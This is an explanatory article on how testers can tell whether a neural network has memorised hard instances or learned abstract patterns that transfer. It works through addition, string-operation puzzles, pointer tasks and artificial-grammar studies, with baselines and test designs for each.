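# How to Tell Whether a Neural Network Has Memorised Hard Instances or Learned an Abstract Pattern That Transfers

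## What memorising an instance and learning an abstract motif mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. When the trained network solves a hard problem, its weights may contain the solution to that problem, solutions to similar problems, or something more general that would also solve problems absent from the training data. Researchers mostly discuss this distinction using the terms memorisation and generalisation, each of which has several meanings.

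One way to answer 47 + 48 is to look it up in a table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Another is to use the procedure children learn at school: you add 7 and 8, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 4, 4 and the carried 1. Both methods give 95, so you can't tell from the answer alone which one was used.

The difference matters for AI safety because testers have to use the situations they tried to predict how a model will behave in ones they did not. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from the point that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ everywhere else. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may have a general tendency to refuse such requests, or the request may resemble ones its developers used in training, and the test result is the same in both cases.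 Good behaviour in a test is evidence about new situations only if whatever produced it carries over to them.

### The terms, on the addition table

An instance is a single problem or example, such as 47 + 48, one sentence or one chess position. A network has memorised an instance to the extent that its output depends on having trained on that instance, beyond what the general regularities in the data would give. For example, if a network trained on an addition table answers 95 to 47 + 48, and a second network trained the same way but without that entry also answers 95, then the first network had not memorised the entry in this sense, however often it appeared in training.

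A motif is an abstract pattern with open slots that many different instances share. Wu, Thalmann and Schulz distinguish two kinds in *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*. The first kind fixes only where items repeat, so ACCA and BEEB both follow the pattern XYYX even though they have no letter in common. The second kind fixes most of the sequence, as in AXCD, where X marks a slot that one of several letters can fill. The addition table contains both kinds. The sums 12 + 21 and 45 + 54 share the repetition pattern XY + YX, while 20 + 7, 50 + 7 and 80 + 7 share a fixed frame with one slot, X0 + 7 = X7. The carrying procedure is a larger motif, with slots for all the digits.

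Causal structure means which variables in a task influence which others, whatever they look like on the page. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes each column of an addition by its raw sum *r* (the digits in the column added up), the carry *c* coming in from the right, and the output digit *s*. For two numbers the relations are simple:

- *s* = (*r* + *c*) mod 10, the last digit of the column's total;
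- the carry passed to the next column is 1 if *r* + *c* is at least 10, and otherwise 0.

In column addition, the units digits can affect the tens digit of the answer only through the carry. Replacing the digits with letters doesn't change this structure. Dropping the carry, so that 47 + 48 "equals" 85, removes that influence, even though the problem looks the same. Counting in base nine is a milder change, because the carry still passes from column to column and just happens at nine instead of ten.

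Transfer is better performance on new tasks because of something learned on earlier ones. A network shows transfer if, after training on the table, it learns three-digit sums faster than an otherwise identical network without that training. Good performance on three-digit sums isn't enough to show transfer, because those sums may have been in the network's training data.

The carrying procedure also needs some memorised material, which Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, call "unit rules". Working out 42 + 57, for example, requires knowing that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. They count a model as following rules if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. For sums below 100, this criterion only weakly separates the procedure from the full table, because a training set can cover the table too. The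 distinction becomes clearer with larger numbers, because each extra digit multiplies the size of the table by a hundred. Three-digit numbers already need a million entries, while the procedure still uses the same 200 column cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry).

### Why complex instances are a special problem

"Complex" can mean that an instance has no short description or that its solution takes many steps. Description length is the meaning that bears on storage. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the minimum description length framework, in which a hypothesis *H* captures real structure in data *D* only if

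L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*),

that is, if stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves unexplained takes fewer bits than listing the data outright. Listing the answers in the addition table at eight bits each takes 80,000 bits. The 200 column cases at five bits each (four for the digit, one for the carry) take 1,000, plus a short instruction for moving from column to column. Pure memorisation is the limiting case where nothing gets shorter and the description grows with the amount of data.

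If every answer in the table is replaced with a random number, no short rule produces the answers, so a network that gets them right must have stored them. Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), ran this control on a small language model (a network that learns to predict text) doing binary arithmetic. With random outputs, the model needed 1,000 passes through the training data to reach 87.8% accuracy on that data, far more than with real arithmetic, and its accuracy on held-out problems never rose. They infer that the model had found some way of computing real arithmetic. The result is good evidence against plain storage but weaker evidence that the model learned a procedure, because in real arithmetic, unlike in the random version, neighbouring problems have neighbouring answers, which also helps a learner that only interpolates.

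When a network solves a complex instance that follows a rule, it may have learned the rule or memorised the instance. For example, the sum of two fifty-digit numbers looks as irregular as a random string, yet a network can produce it by carrying digits or by having stored that very sum. The difficulty of the instance alone does not show which it did. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares this to a student whose exam repeats familiar questions. Memorisation and learning explain a good mark equally well, and only different questions on the same material would separate them.

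A tester needs to know whether a learner could find the rule from the training data, not just whether a rule exists. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but a learner that sees only the digits has no way to find the rule behind them. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model predicting those digits never got its loss below one bit per digit, which is no better than guessing. Simple statistics show no pattern in the Rudin–Shapiro sequence either, but each term is a simple function of its position, and the loss on that sequence fell to 0.04 bits after a million symbols. When the rule cannot be found from the training data, the instance behaves like a random one, and a correct answer again suggests memorisation.

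### Five explanations of a correct answer

Psychologists and linguists argued over this distinction long before researchers applied it to language models. On a rule account, a person classifies a new object by the few features that matter, while on an exemplar account, they classify it by its overall likeness to remembered examples. Linguists similarly argued that speakers know sentences in terms of symbols such as "noun", which word sequences alone would not supply. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted the psychologists' experimental designs to machines. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A learner that follows a rule notices that shape made no difference among the feps and answers "dax".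 A learner that goes by likeness is equally likely to give either answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Standard neural networks in the paper's experiments leaned towards exemplars.

In general, there are more than two possible explanations for how a network gets an answer right. The simplest is lookup, where the network returns 95 for 47 + 48 because that sum was in its training data. Lookup can also help with longer additions. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that a network could store all the two-digit sums, split longer additions into two-digit pieces and score fairly well without adding correctly. They could not tell how much their own network relied on memorisation, because its test problems came from the same distribution as its training problems.

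A network may instead answer by similarity to stored exemplars or fragments. Hu and colleagues tested this on the 0-to-99 addition table with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When trained on a random 70% of the table, it got all the remaining sums right. They then removed a square of 441 neighbouring sums around 50 + 50 and trained on everything else, more than 95% of the table. GPT-2 succeeded near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, where the sums had no close neighbours in the training data. A network that had learned to carry digits should have succeeded in the middle too.

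When the same researchers trained the model to write out its steps, it solved 42 + 43 inside the square but failed on 47 + 48, because the step 4 + 4 + 1 had never occurred in training. They interpreted this, too, as reliance on cases. That interpretation can be challenged, because a learner that carried correctly but looked up each column sum in a stored list would also lack that entry. The result shows that the model had moved from reusing whole sums to reusing single steps, which is closer to using a rule.

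The network could also have learned a set of local rules of thumb, none of which amounts to addition. For 47 + 48, one rule might be that a 7 and an 8 in the units place give an answer ending in 5, and another that two numbers just under 50 add up to something in the nineties. Only 95 fits both rules, so the network can get the right answer without carrying. Even a single crude rule, adding each column without carrying and writing out the leftmost total in full, gives the right answer for 5,500 of the 10,000 sums.

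In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that Llama3-8B, an openly available language model, does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. On 226 − 68, for instance, one unit of the network responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. The combined effect of many such units produces 158. They also warn that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently, because Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol and so does not receive the separate digits that a carrying procedure needs. The matter is in dispute even for closely related models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information about carrying appears at particular stages of processing in the chat version of Llama3-8B, which looks more like an ordered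 procedure.

Most people hope the explanation is an abstract motif, a pattern whose slots take any suitable content. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example outside arithmetic. A network can place Paris in Europe because training fixed the positions of Paris, France and Europe relative to one another, without anything like the rule "if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z". The paper proposes testing for the rule with an unseen chain, Kyoto, Japan, Asia. To make the test fair, the tester has to supply the premise that Kyoto is in Japan, because the rule can't provide a missing fact.

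Finally, a network may do several of these at once. If the addition table had fifty misprints, its shortest description would be the carrying procedure plus a list of exceptions. Each exception takes 22 bits (14 to identify the entry and eight for the wrong answer), so the list adds 1,100 bits, and the total is still far below the 80,000 needed to store the whole table. A learner that compresses well will therefore store some instances and derive the rest. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the field, adds that storing an oddity such as the penguin separately can protect what a network has learned about birds in general. Freeborn also expects networks to contain some memorised material alongside real structure. A mixture is probably the best default assumption for a large model, but it is also the hardest to refute, because it fits almost any score unless someone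 says in advance which instances are stored and which are derived.

### What each explanation predicts

The five can be told apart when a tester changes the problem. In the last column, the tester tells the network not to carry, so the correct answer to 47 + 48 is 85.

| Explanation | Unseen combination (47 + 48 absent from training) | New symbols (letters for digits, with a key) | Larger problems (more digits) | Changed causal structure (no carrying) |
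|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the instance | Fails | Fails | Fails | Still answers 95 |
| Similarity to exemplars or fragments | Succeeds if close neighbours or all the pieces were in training | Fails unless the new problems resemble familiar ones | Succeeds only where familiar pieces suffice | Pulled towards 95 |
| Local rules of thumb | Succeeds where enough rules overlap | Mostly fails, since the rules respond to particular symbols | Declines beyond the range the rules cover | Errors wherever an old rule no longer holds |
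| Abstract motif | Succeeds if the unit rules are known | Succeeds once the key is applied | Succeeds, apart from slips that build up with length | Answers 85 if the carry is a separable step |
| Mixture | Succeeds on regular cases, fails on exceptions | Keeps the regular part, loses the stored part | Keeps the regular part | 95 on heavily stored sums, the new answer elsewhere |

Success on unseen combinations rules out lookup but does little to distinguish the other possibilities, as GPT-2's perfect score on the randomly chosen 30% shows. In the last column, only sums that require a carry are informative, because a sum such as 42 + 43 gives 85 with or without carrying.

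Failure on larger problems is hard to interpret because larger problems also take more steps to solve. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long, writing just the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model that did not run code. For Claude Opus 4.1, 87.9% of the errors came from either misaligning the two numbers or misjudging a borderline carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. If a model slips on each borderline carry with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2% slip rate leaves only a 74% chance of success over fifteen borderline carries. This formula matched the position of the first carrying error closely for some models and loosely for others. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models lack a reliable implementation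 of addition. That is fair, but an unreliable procedure is different from a memorised table with missing entries, and where the errors fall is better evidence of which one a model has than how many errors it makes.

New symbols complicate a test of addition because the network has to translate them before it can add. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek sums of three- to five-digit numbers in which words or strings of letters replaced the digits, with a key showing which digit each one stood for. With meaningless strings, the models nearly always recognised that they had a sum to do. When the words formed a question, such as one about the capital of France, the two models trained to reason at length before answering sometimes answered the question instead. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that these models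 could not add with unfamiliar symbols, when in fact they had failed to recognise the sum.

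## Building tasks that change one aspect at a time

Replacing the digits of a sum with words changes more than the symbols, and most ready-made problems are similarly hard to change in only one respect. A tester can avoid this by writing a task generator, a program that creates problems and computes their answers. The program has a separate setting for each aspect of a problem, so the tester can change one and keep the rest fixed.

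### Writing the generator

The tester begins by writing down the hidden structure, which is whatever determines the answer apart from the particular symbols. In an artificial world of levers and doors, for example, it could be a list of which lever opens which door. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, did this for puzzles about strings of letters. They took 24 operations from earlier work, each of which turns one string into another, and added ten "routing mechanisms", which decide what each step receives as its input. One of these passes only the first step's output to the third step, while another joins the outputs of the first two steps. The structure of a puzzle is then a list with one entry per step,

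σ = ((f₁, ρ₁), (f₂, ρ₂), …),

where fₜ is the operation at step t and ρₜ is the routing. To make a puzzle, the program picks a structure and a random string x of 3 to 10 letters, then works out the input uₜ and output yₜ of each step in turn:

uₜ = ρₜ(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) and yₜ = fₜ(uₜ).

The last output is the answer. The model's input contains the string and an expression naming the operations, but never their definitions, so the model has to learn from training what each operation does.

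The generator then needs a separate setting for each of these:

- **Symbols:** which letters the strings use.
- **Irrelevant context:** text in the prompt that has no bearing on the answer.
- **Size:** how many letters a string has.
- **Depth:** how many operations the model must apply.
- **Combination of parts:** which operations occur together, and in what order.
- **Rate of exceptions:** what share of training problems have an answer that breaks the rule, like misprints in the addition table.

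The model trains with all six settings fixed. The tester then makes one test set for each setting, changing only that setting, and another set in which only the strings are new. The score on this last set is the baseline for the others.

Where possible, the aspects held fixed should stay within a fixed range rather than at a single value. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of exactly four letters. Every training answer also had four letters, so the training data supported the rule "answers have four letters" as well as it supported the operations. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model wrote a four-letter answer. The models solved every four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters. Results at other lengths improved when the researchers grouped and cut the training text into pieces of varying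 length.

### Holding out structures

Testers usually make a test set by holding out instances at random. If a tester holds out a fifth of the 456,976 four-letter strings but trains on every pairing of operations, the model may have practised each test problem's pairing on thousands of other strings. A good score then rules out lookup of whole problems, but the model may have learned "reverse, then double the last letter" as a single operation that it can't separate into its two steps. To find out, the tester has to split the data by structure and test on pairings that never occurred in training. Kong and colleagues count a problem as new only if its structure was absent from all the training they gave the model, no matter how unfamiliar the string is.

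Every component of a held-out structure must still occur in training, because failure on an operation absent from training is not evidence about the model's ability to combine operations. Kong and colleagues measured the effect of omitting operations from part of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions. In the second, reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and received a reward only when the final string was right. In one version, they left four of the operations out of the first stage, but the second stage always included every operation.

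| Accuracy (%) | Familiar structure, 2 steps | Familiar structure, 3 steps | New structure, 2 steps | New structure, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operations, after fine-tuning | 91 | 83 | 30 | 22 |
| All operations, after reinforcement learning | 99 | 98 | 67 | 55 |
| Four missing at first, after fine-tuning | 90 | 84 | 24 | 15 |
| Four missing at first, after reinforcement learning | 99 | 96 | 52 | 36 |

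The gap is slight on familiar structures, but it is 19 points on new three-step ones at the end of training. How a component occurs in training also matters. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning stage. Putting them back as single-step problems did little for accuracy on deeper puzzles, while putting them back inside combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. A tester should therefore combine each operation with several others in training.

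### An illustration with eight operations

In an invented example, a tester defines eight operations, F1 to F8, that only move, copy or delete letters, such as reversing a string or moving its first letter to the end. The right answer is therefore clear whatever the letters are. The operations form 64 ordered pairs, including each operation followed by itself. The tester lays these out in a grid, with a row for each first operation and a column for each second one, and holds out two squares in every row and every column. This holds out 16 pairs and leaves 48 for training, in which each operation still comes first in six pairs and second in six.

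The training strings have three to five letters from A to T. This gives about 160 million possible problems, and the network trains on 200,000 of them. The letters U to Z appear in training only in strings that the network must copy unchanged, so it has encountered them but never applied an operation to them.

Suppose the network writes each letter correctly 99.5% of the time. With about four letters to write at each of two steps, a network that uses the right method gets 0.995^8, or 96%, of its answers right. With eight-letter strings it gets 0.995^16, or 92%. The rival explanations then predict roughly these scores:

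| Explanation | Only the strings new | Only the letters new | Only the length new (8 letters) | Only the pairing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of whole problems | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity to stored problems | Up to 96% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rules of thumb for each pairing and length, such as "the answer starts with the fourth letter" | 96% | 96% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Eight reusable operations | 96% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
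| Mixture: six reusable operations, two known only through rules of thumb for trained pairings | 96% | 96% | 54% | 48% |

New pairings distinguish the rules of thumb from reusable operations, but new letters don't, because the rules and the operations both work with any letters. The figures for the mixture are based on the assumption that the two non-reusable operations affect 8 of the 16 held-out pairings and 20 of the 48 trained ones.

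A score of 48% on new pairings could also come from a network that has learned all eight operations but applies them unreliably when the pairing is unfamiliar. A tester can distinguish this network from the mixture by scoring each pairing separately. The mixture gets about 96% on eight pairings and close to 0% on the other eight, whereas general unreliability would give scores spread around 48%. The low scores in the table are estimates, and a tester can replace them with measured scores by training a pure memoriser on the same problems.

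### Scores on new combinations

After fine-tuning, Kong and colleagues' model solved 83% of three-step puzzles with familiar structures and 22% of those with new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 98% and 55%. If it had only made the model more reliable at what it could already do, by the same proportion on both kinds of puzzle, the score on new structures would have risen to about 26%, so something else must account for most of the gain. The researchers' explanation is that worked solutions show each operation only in familiar combinations, and that the model learns to separate the operations when it tries many solutions of its own and is rewarded for the right ones. The scores fit this explanation, although 55% is still far below 98%. An average over structures also doesn't show whether the model fails on particular combinations or is simply less reliable on all the new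 ones.

Llama had also already been trained on a vast amount of text, so its training data may have included similar operations, and even their combinations, under ordinary names. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch. Their two main operations were F1, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2, which moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to that gives CCYN. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

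On familiar pairings, the models got every problem right. When trained on three of the four pairings and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. Even that may be coincidence, because the two operations give the same result on a few strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

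The result supports a narrower conclusion, because two operations are too few for this test. If the held-out pairing is F2 followed by F2, then F2 in first place is always followed by F1 in training, and a model can get those examples right without using the second label. In the tests, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then got the answer wrong, as expected if they had learned this regularity. They had not learned to treat the labels as independent instructions, but little in their training required it. In the grid of eight operations, each first operation has six partners in training, so the network has to use the second label.

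### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern of failure in models of two different designs, with between 62,000 and three billion weights. As a further check on whether small models trained on a toy task represent large language models, which they may not, they also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the task. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both models solved every two-step problem but almost none with one or three steps.

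This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the models had too few weights. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the training data had too little variety, since the large models also learned the task from only a handful of combinations, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can teach a capable model a narrow habit. Kong and colleagues' model, about the same size as LLaMA3-8B, did much better on new combinations after training with 24 operations. The two studies differ in other ways too, including the use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests that variety matters but doesn't establish it. Outsiders can't make a split by structure for the leading commercial models, because they don't know which structures the training data contained.

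Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. It states that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of problems. When the test consists entirely of structures absent from training, Δ equals 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest error possible. The theorem then permits anything from perfect success to complete failure, and it would hold just as well for a model that had learned the operations perfectly. So the case for the mirage rests on the experiments.

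### A setting for complexity

In the string puzzles, complexity means the number of steps. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier design that varied how many parts of the input the answer depends on. The network receives a row of 11 digits. The first digit is a pointer. A pointer of 0 selects the digit right after it, a pointer of 1 selects the next digit, and so on. For the row 2 5 8 1 9 4 0 3 7 6 2, the pointer is 2 and the answer is 1. To make the task more complex, the tester has the network add up several digits from that position onwards and give the last digit of the total. With three digits, 1 + 9 + 4 is 14, so the answer is 4.

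Changing any one of the three digits changes the answer, so a network that copies the answer from a very similar stored example will usually be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this with noise sensitivity, the probability that the answer changes when each bit of the input flips with a small probability δ. Noise sensitivity rose steadily with the number of digits added together. It didn't rise steadily when the answer was the most common digit, and when the answer was the largest or smallest digit, the task became easier as the number of digits grew. A tester therefore can't assume that raising a complexity setting makes the task harder.

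A network can still get a perfect score on a complex version of the task by memorising. When the task was to add *m* more digits to the first one selected, one type of network needed about 5 × 10^(*m*+3) training examples to reach 100%. There are only 10^(*m*+2) combinations of a pointer and the digits it selects, so the training set held about 50 examples of each. The researchers therefore kept certain selections, such as 0, 1 and 2 in any order, out of training and tested only on those. Networks that had learned the training data scored 100% on the held-out selections.

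This is good evidence that those networks had learned to add, because the most similar training examples had different answers. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers held out at most six of the 1,000 possible three-digit selections. They also excluded runs that failed to learn the training data, so the score shows what these networks can learn but little about how often they learn it.

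### How designs go wrong

Holding combinations out of training can teach the network a false regularity. In a version of the pointer task with images, Zhang and colleagues arranged four handwritten digits in a square, with the pointer at the top left. During training, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared at the top right, and other digits were missing from the two lower positions. Every pointer and every digit still occurred somewhere. Two standard image networks learned the training data perfectly but scored below chance on the missing combinations. A pointer of 0 selects the top right, which never held a 1, 2 or 3 in training, so the networks learned that a pointer of 0 rules those answers out. Spreading the held-out combinations evenly, as in the grid of eight operations, weakens such regularities but doesn't remove them, because each operation still has two partners it never appears with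 in training.

A held-out pairing of operations can also give the same results as a trained one, which lets a model pass the test without learning to recombine them. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on F1 followed by F2 and tested them on F2 followed by F1. The models got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that ignored the labels and applied F1 then F2, as in training, would score 100%. When the researchers paired F2 with a third operation, which reverses the string, the order mattered and the score fell from 100% to zero. In the grid of eight, if two of the 16 held-out pairings always gave the same result as a trained pairing, a network with no reusable operations could score 12%. The generator can check for this by running every held-out and trained pairing on the same few thousand strings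 and comparing the results.

Sometimes two aspects change together without the tester noticing. Zhao and colleagues tested sensitivity to format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the problem. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% when they disturbed 5% of the symbols, and to 1.1% when they disturbed 30%. But deleting a letter also shortens the string, and a change of length alone brought their other models' scores to zero. Deleting an operation label turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem with a different answer. Part of what looks like sensitivity to format may therefore be difficulty with new lengths and numbers of steps.

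New problems are often harder as well as unfamiliar. The best way to separate the two effects is to train a second network on all 64 pairings, as a matched control, and give it the same test on the 16. If it scores 96%, those pairings are no harder than the rest, so a low score from the first network must come from their being new. The tester can also make the new problems easier than the old ones. One of Zhao and colleagues' models had learned to apply F1 twice, which restores the original string. When asked to apply F1 once to AABD, the model wrote a stretch of extra letters and then answered AABD, the right answer for two applications. Applying F1 once is less work than applying it twice, so difficulty can't explain the mistake.

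A model that fails on longer chains of operations may seem unable to combine operations when its actual problem is length. Kong and colleagues trained a model on three-step puzzles and tested it on four-step ones, where it got 4.8% right after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this score to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-step puzzles raised it to 42.6%. These scores can be compared fairly because they come from the same test. The 42.6% is harder to interpret on its own, because a four-step puzzle is both longer than anything in training and a new combination of operations.

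With eight operations, a tester can separate depth from combination. Of the 512 possible three-step chains, 288 contain only neighbouring pairs that occurred in training, such as F1, F2, F3 when both F1–F2 and F2–F3 were among the 48 training pairs. These chains mainly test depth, while the 16 held-out pairs test combination at the usual depth. A network that succeeds on the 288 chains but fails on the 16 pairs can handle longer chains than those it was trained on, but only when every neighbouring pair is familiar.

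## Finding out what a pure memoriser would score

A network that gets 60% of problems with new symbols right may not have learned anything abstract. A learner without abstractions might also score 60%, by guessing some answers and working out others from stored pieces of the training data. A tester can find out by giving the same problems to a pure memoriser, a learner built so that it can only store what it saw. Psychologists who studied how people learn artificial grammars ran into this problem long before machine learning researchers did.

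### Untrained people and stored fragments

In an artificial-grammar experiment, people memorise strings of letters such as MSSVS and VXRRM, which all follow a hidden set of rules. The experimenter then tells them about the existence of the rules and asks them to judge whether new strings follow the same rules. Half of the new strings do, so guessing gives 50%. People usually score higher than that. When the new strings use entirely different letters, scores typically fall to between 55% and 60%, but they are still usually above chance. Many psychologists took this above-chance performance as proof that people had learned the grammar in an abstract form, because none of the memorised letters appear in the test.

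Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, objected that most of these studies compared trained people's scores with chance when they should have compared them with untrained people's scores. Untrained people scored 56% in one study, 57% in another and 60% in unpublished data, though they scored at chance in three other studies.

Someone could beat chance without training by noticing which letters the strings start with. In a set of 50 test strings that several of the studies used, every grammatical string starts with one of two letters, while eight of the 25 ungrammatical ones start with something else. Someone who rejects those eight and guesses on the rest, calling half of all 50 strings grammatical, will get about 60% right on average. This strategy works whichever letters the strings use. In Redington and Chater's data, six of those eight strings were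 among the ten ungrammatical ones that untrained people found easiest.

They still think transfer is probably real, because it also appears in the better-controlled studies (in one, trained people scored 59% with new letters and untrained people scored 51%). But they argue that transfer doesn't require abstract knowledge. Suppose a learner has stored only the letter pairs VX and XV and then sees the string BFBF. If B stands for V and F for X, every pair in the string is familiar, so the learner accepts it. It rejects BFFB, because FF would have to stand for VV or XX, and it has stored neither. This learner has stored nothing abstract, and it matches new letters to old ones only during the test.

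Redington and Chater built simple models of this kind and gave them the materials from published experiments. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements with new symbols.

| Change of symbols | People | Stored pairs | Stored triples, with the starts and ends of strings marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to other letters (1991 study) | 56 | 50 | 67 |
| Letters to other letters (later study) | 59 | 50 | 72 |
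| Letters to musical tones, and the reverse | 55 | 51 | 66 |
| Spoken nonsense words to graphical symbols | 58 | 53 | 70 |
| Graphical symbols to written syllables | 65 | 52 | 59 |

Storing pairs is nearly useless, but the model that stores triples scores higher than people in every row except the last, where no fragment model got above 59%. That exception is weak evidence for abstraction, because the models had to work out a new substitution for every string, while people could use the same one throughout the test. If the model with stored triples already knew the substitution, it would score up to 83% on those materials.

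A tester who changes the symbols in a network's test therefore needs at least two baselines, an untrained learner and a store of fragments that can rename its symbols. Redington and Chater also recommend a crossover design, which works for networks too. The tester trains one network on grammar A and another on grammar B, then gives both the same mixture of strings from the two grammars. Any oddity in the strings themselves affects both networks, so a difference in how the networks sort them must come from their training. A third, untrained network shows how easily the two kinds of string can be told apart without training.

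### Matched boards without the rule

Another approach is to keep the learner the same and remove the rule from the task. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) does this with a game on a seven-by-seven grid of tiles. Each tile hides red or blue, and the player sees a single red tile at the start. The aim is to uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In each version of the game, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a pyramid, a symmetrical pattern or a shape and its copy.

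For each rule, the researchers made control boards, which they call "task metamers", after colours that look the same but consist of different mixtures of light. They made them in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48, using boards that followed the rule. It typically reached an accuracy of 95% to 99%.
2. They started with a board of random colours, hid one tile, asked the network for the probability that it was red, and coloured it at random with that probability.
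3. They repeated this for all 49 tiles, and went through the whole board 20 times.

The resulting boards look like the originals in small areas but usually break the rule somewhere, as you would expect from a good but imperfect network. If the network got each tile right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of boards would have no errors. The method depends on this imperfection, because a network that had learned the rule perfectly would produce only boards that follow it.

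Kumar and colleagues checked the match by comparing the balance of red and blue tiles on the two kinds of board, and how often neighbouring pairs and triples had the same colour. They found significant differences only for the pyramid and symmetry boards. A learner that relied only on these local statistics should do about equally well on both kinds.

The researchers tested 800 people, each of whom played about two dozen boards of a single kind. They also used reinforcement learning to train separate networks for each kind of board, and tested them on new boards of that kind. They scored each player by comparing the number of blue tiles the player uncovered with the number uncovered by a program that clicked at random next to known red tiles.

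On average, people did better on the boards with a rule, while the networks did better on the controls. Three other network designs also did better on the controls. When the researchers trained one network on all eight rules together, it did at least as well on the control boards as on new rule boards for seven of the rules, even though it had never trained on a control board. This is hard to explain if the network was relying on the rules.

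There were exceptions. People did no better with the symmetry rule than without it, and the main network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses. The paper's introduction states that networks beat people on the control boards. The networks were significantly ahead on seven of the eight kinds, but the difference was not significant when the researchers pooled all eight (p = 0.341).

The comparison between people and networks has two weaknesses. People already knew about rectangles and pyramids, whereas the networks started with no prior knowledge. A neural network also made the control boards, so they may contain regularities that other neural networks learn easily, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could address this by making another set of controls without a neural network, for example by shuffling tiles while keeping the counts of matching neighbours fixed. The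 results also come from small networks trained on a single game, and the researchers suggest that training on large datasets might produce a different outcome.

### Training sets that make rules and exemplars disagree

A tester can also choose the training examples so that a rule and a memory of examples lead to different answers to the same question, as in the "dax" and "fep" task from the first section. In that task, Dasgupta and colleagues ask what to call a green circle after each of three different sets of training objects.

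Suppose an exemplar model gives a stored object a similarity of 0.2 to the green circle if the two differ in one feature, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if they differ in both. (The value 0.2 is invented.) The probability that the model answers "dax" is the total similarity of the stored daxes divided by the total similarity of all the stored objects. After training on all three objects, for example, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.2), or 45%.

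| Training objects | Rule learner says "dax" | Exemplar model says "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on whether it picks colour or shape | 50% |
| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | 100% | 83% |
| Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | 100% | 45% |

The last row adds only a purple circle called "fep" to the row before it. The rule "green things are daxes and purple things are feps" already gets this example right, so a rule learner's answer should not change. The exemplar model's score falls by 38 points because its examples now include a fep that is also a circle. Dasgupta and colleagues use this fall to measure reliance on exemplars. The second row also checks whether the learner picked up the colour rule and can apply it to a new shape. The first row shows whether the learner finds one feature easier to learn than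 the other.

Before applying the measure to neural networks, the researchers tried it on learners they already understood. A linear classifier, which can't store individual examples, showed no fall, while a method that classifies by similarity to its training data showed a large fall. Small neural networks showed a smaller fall.

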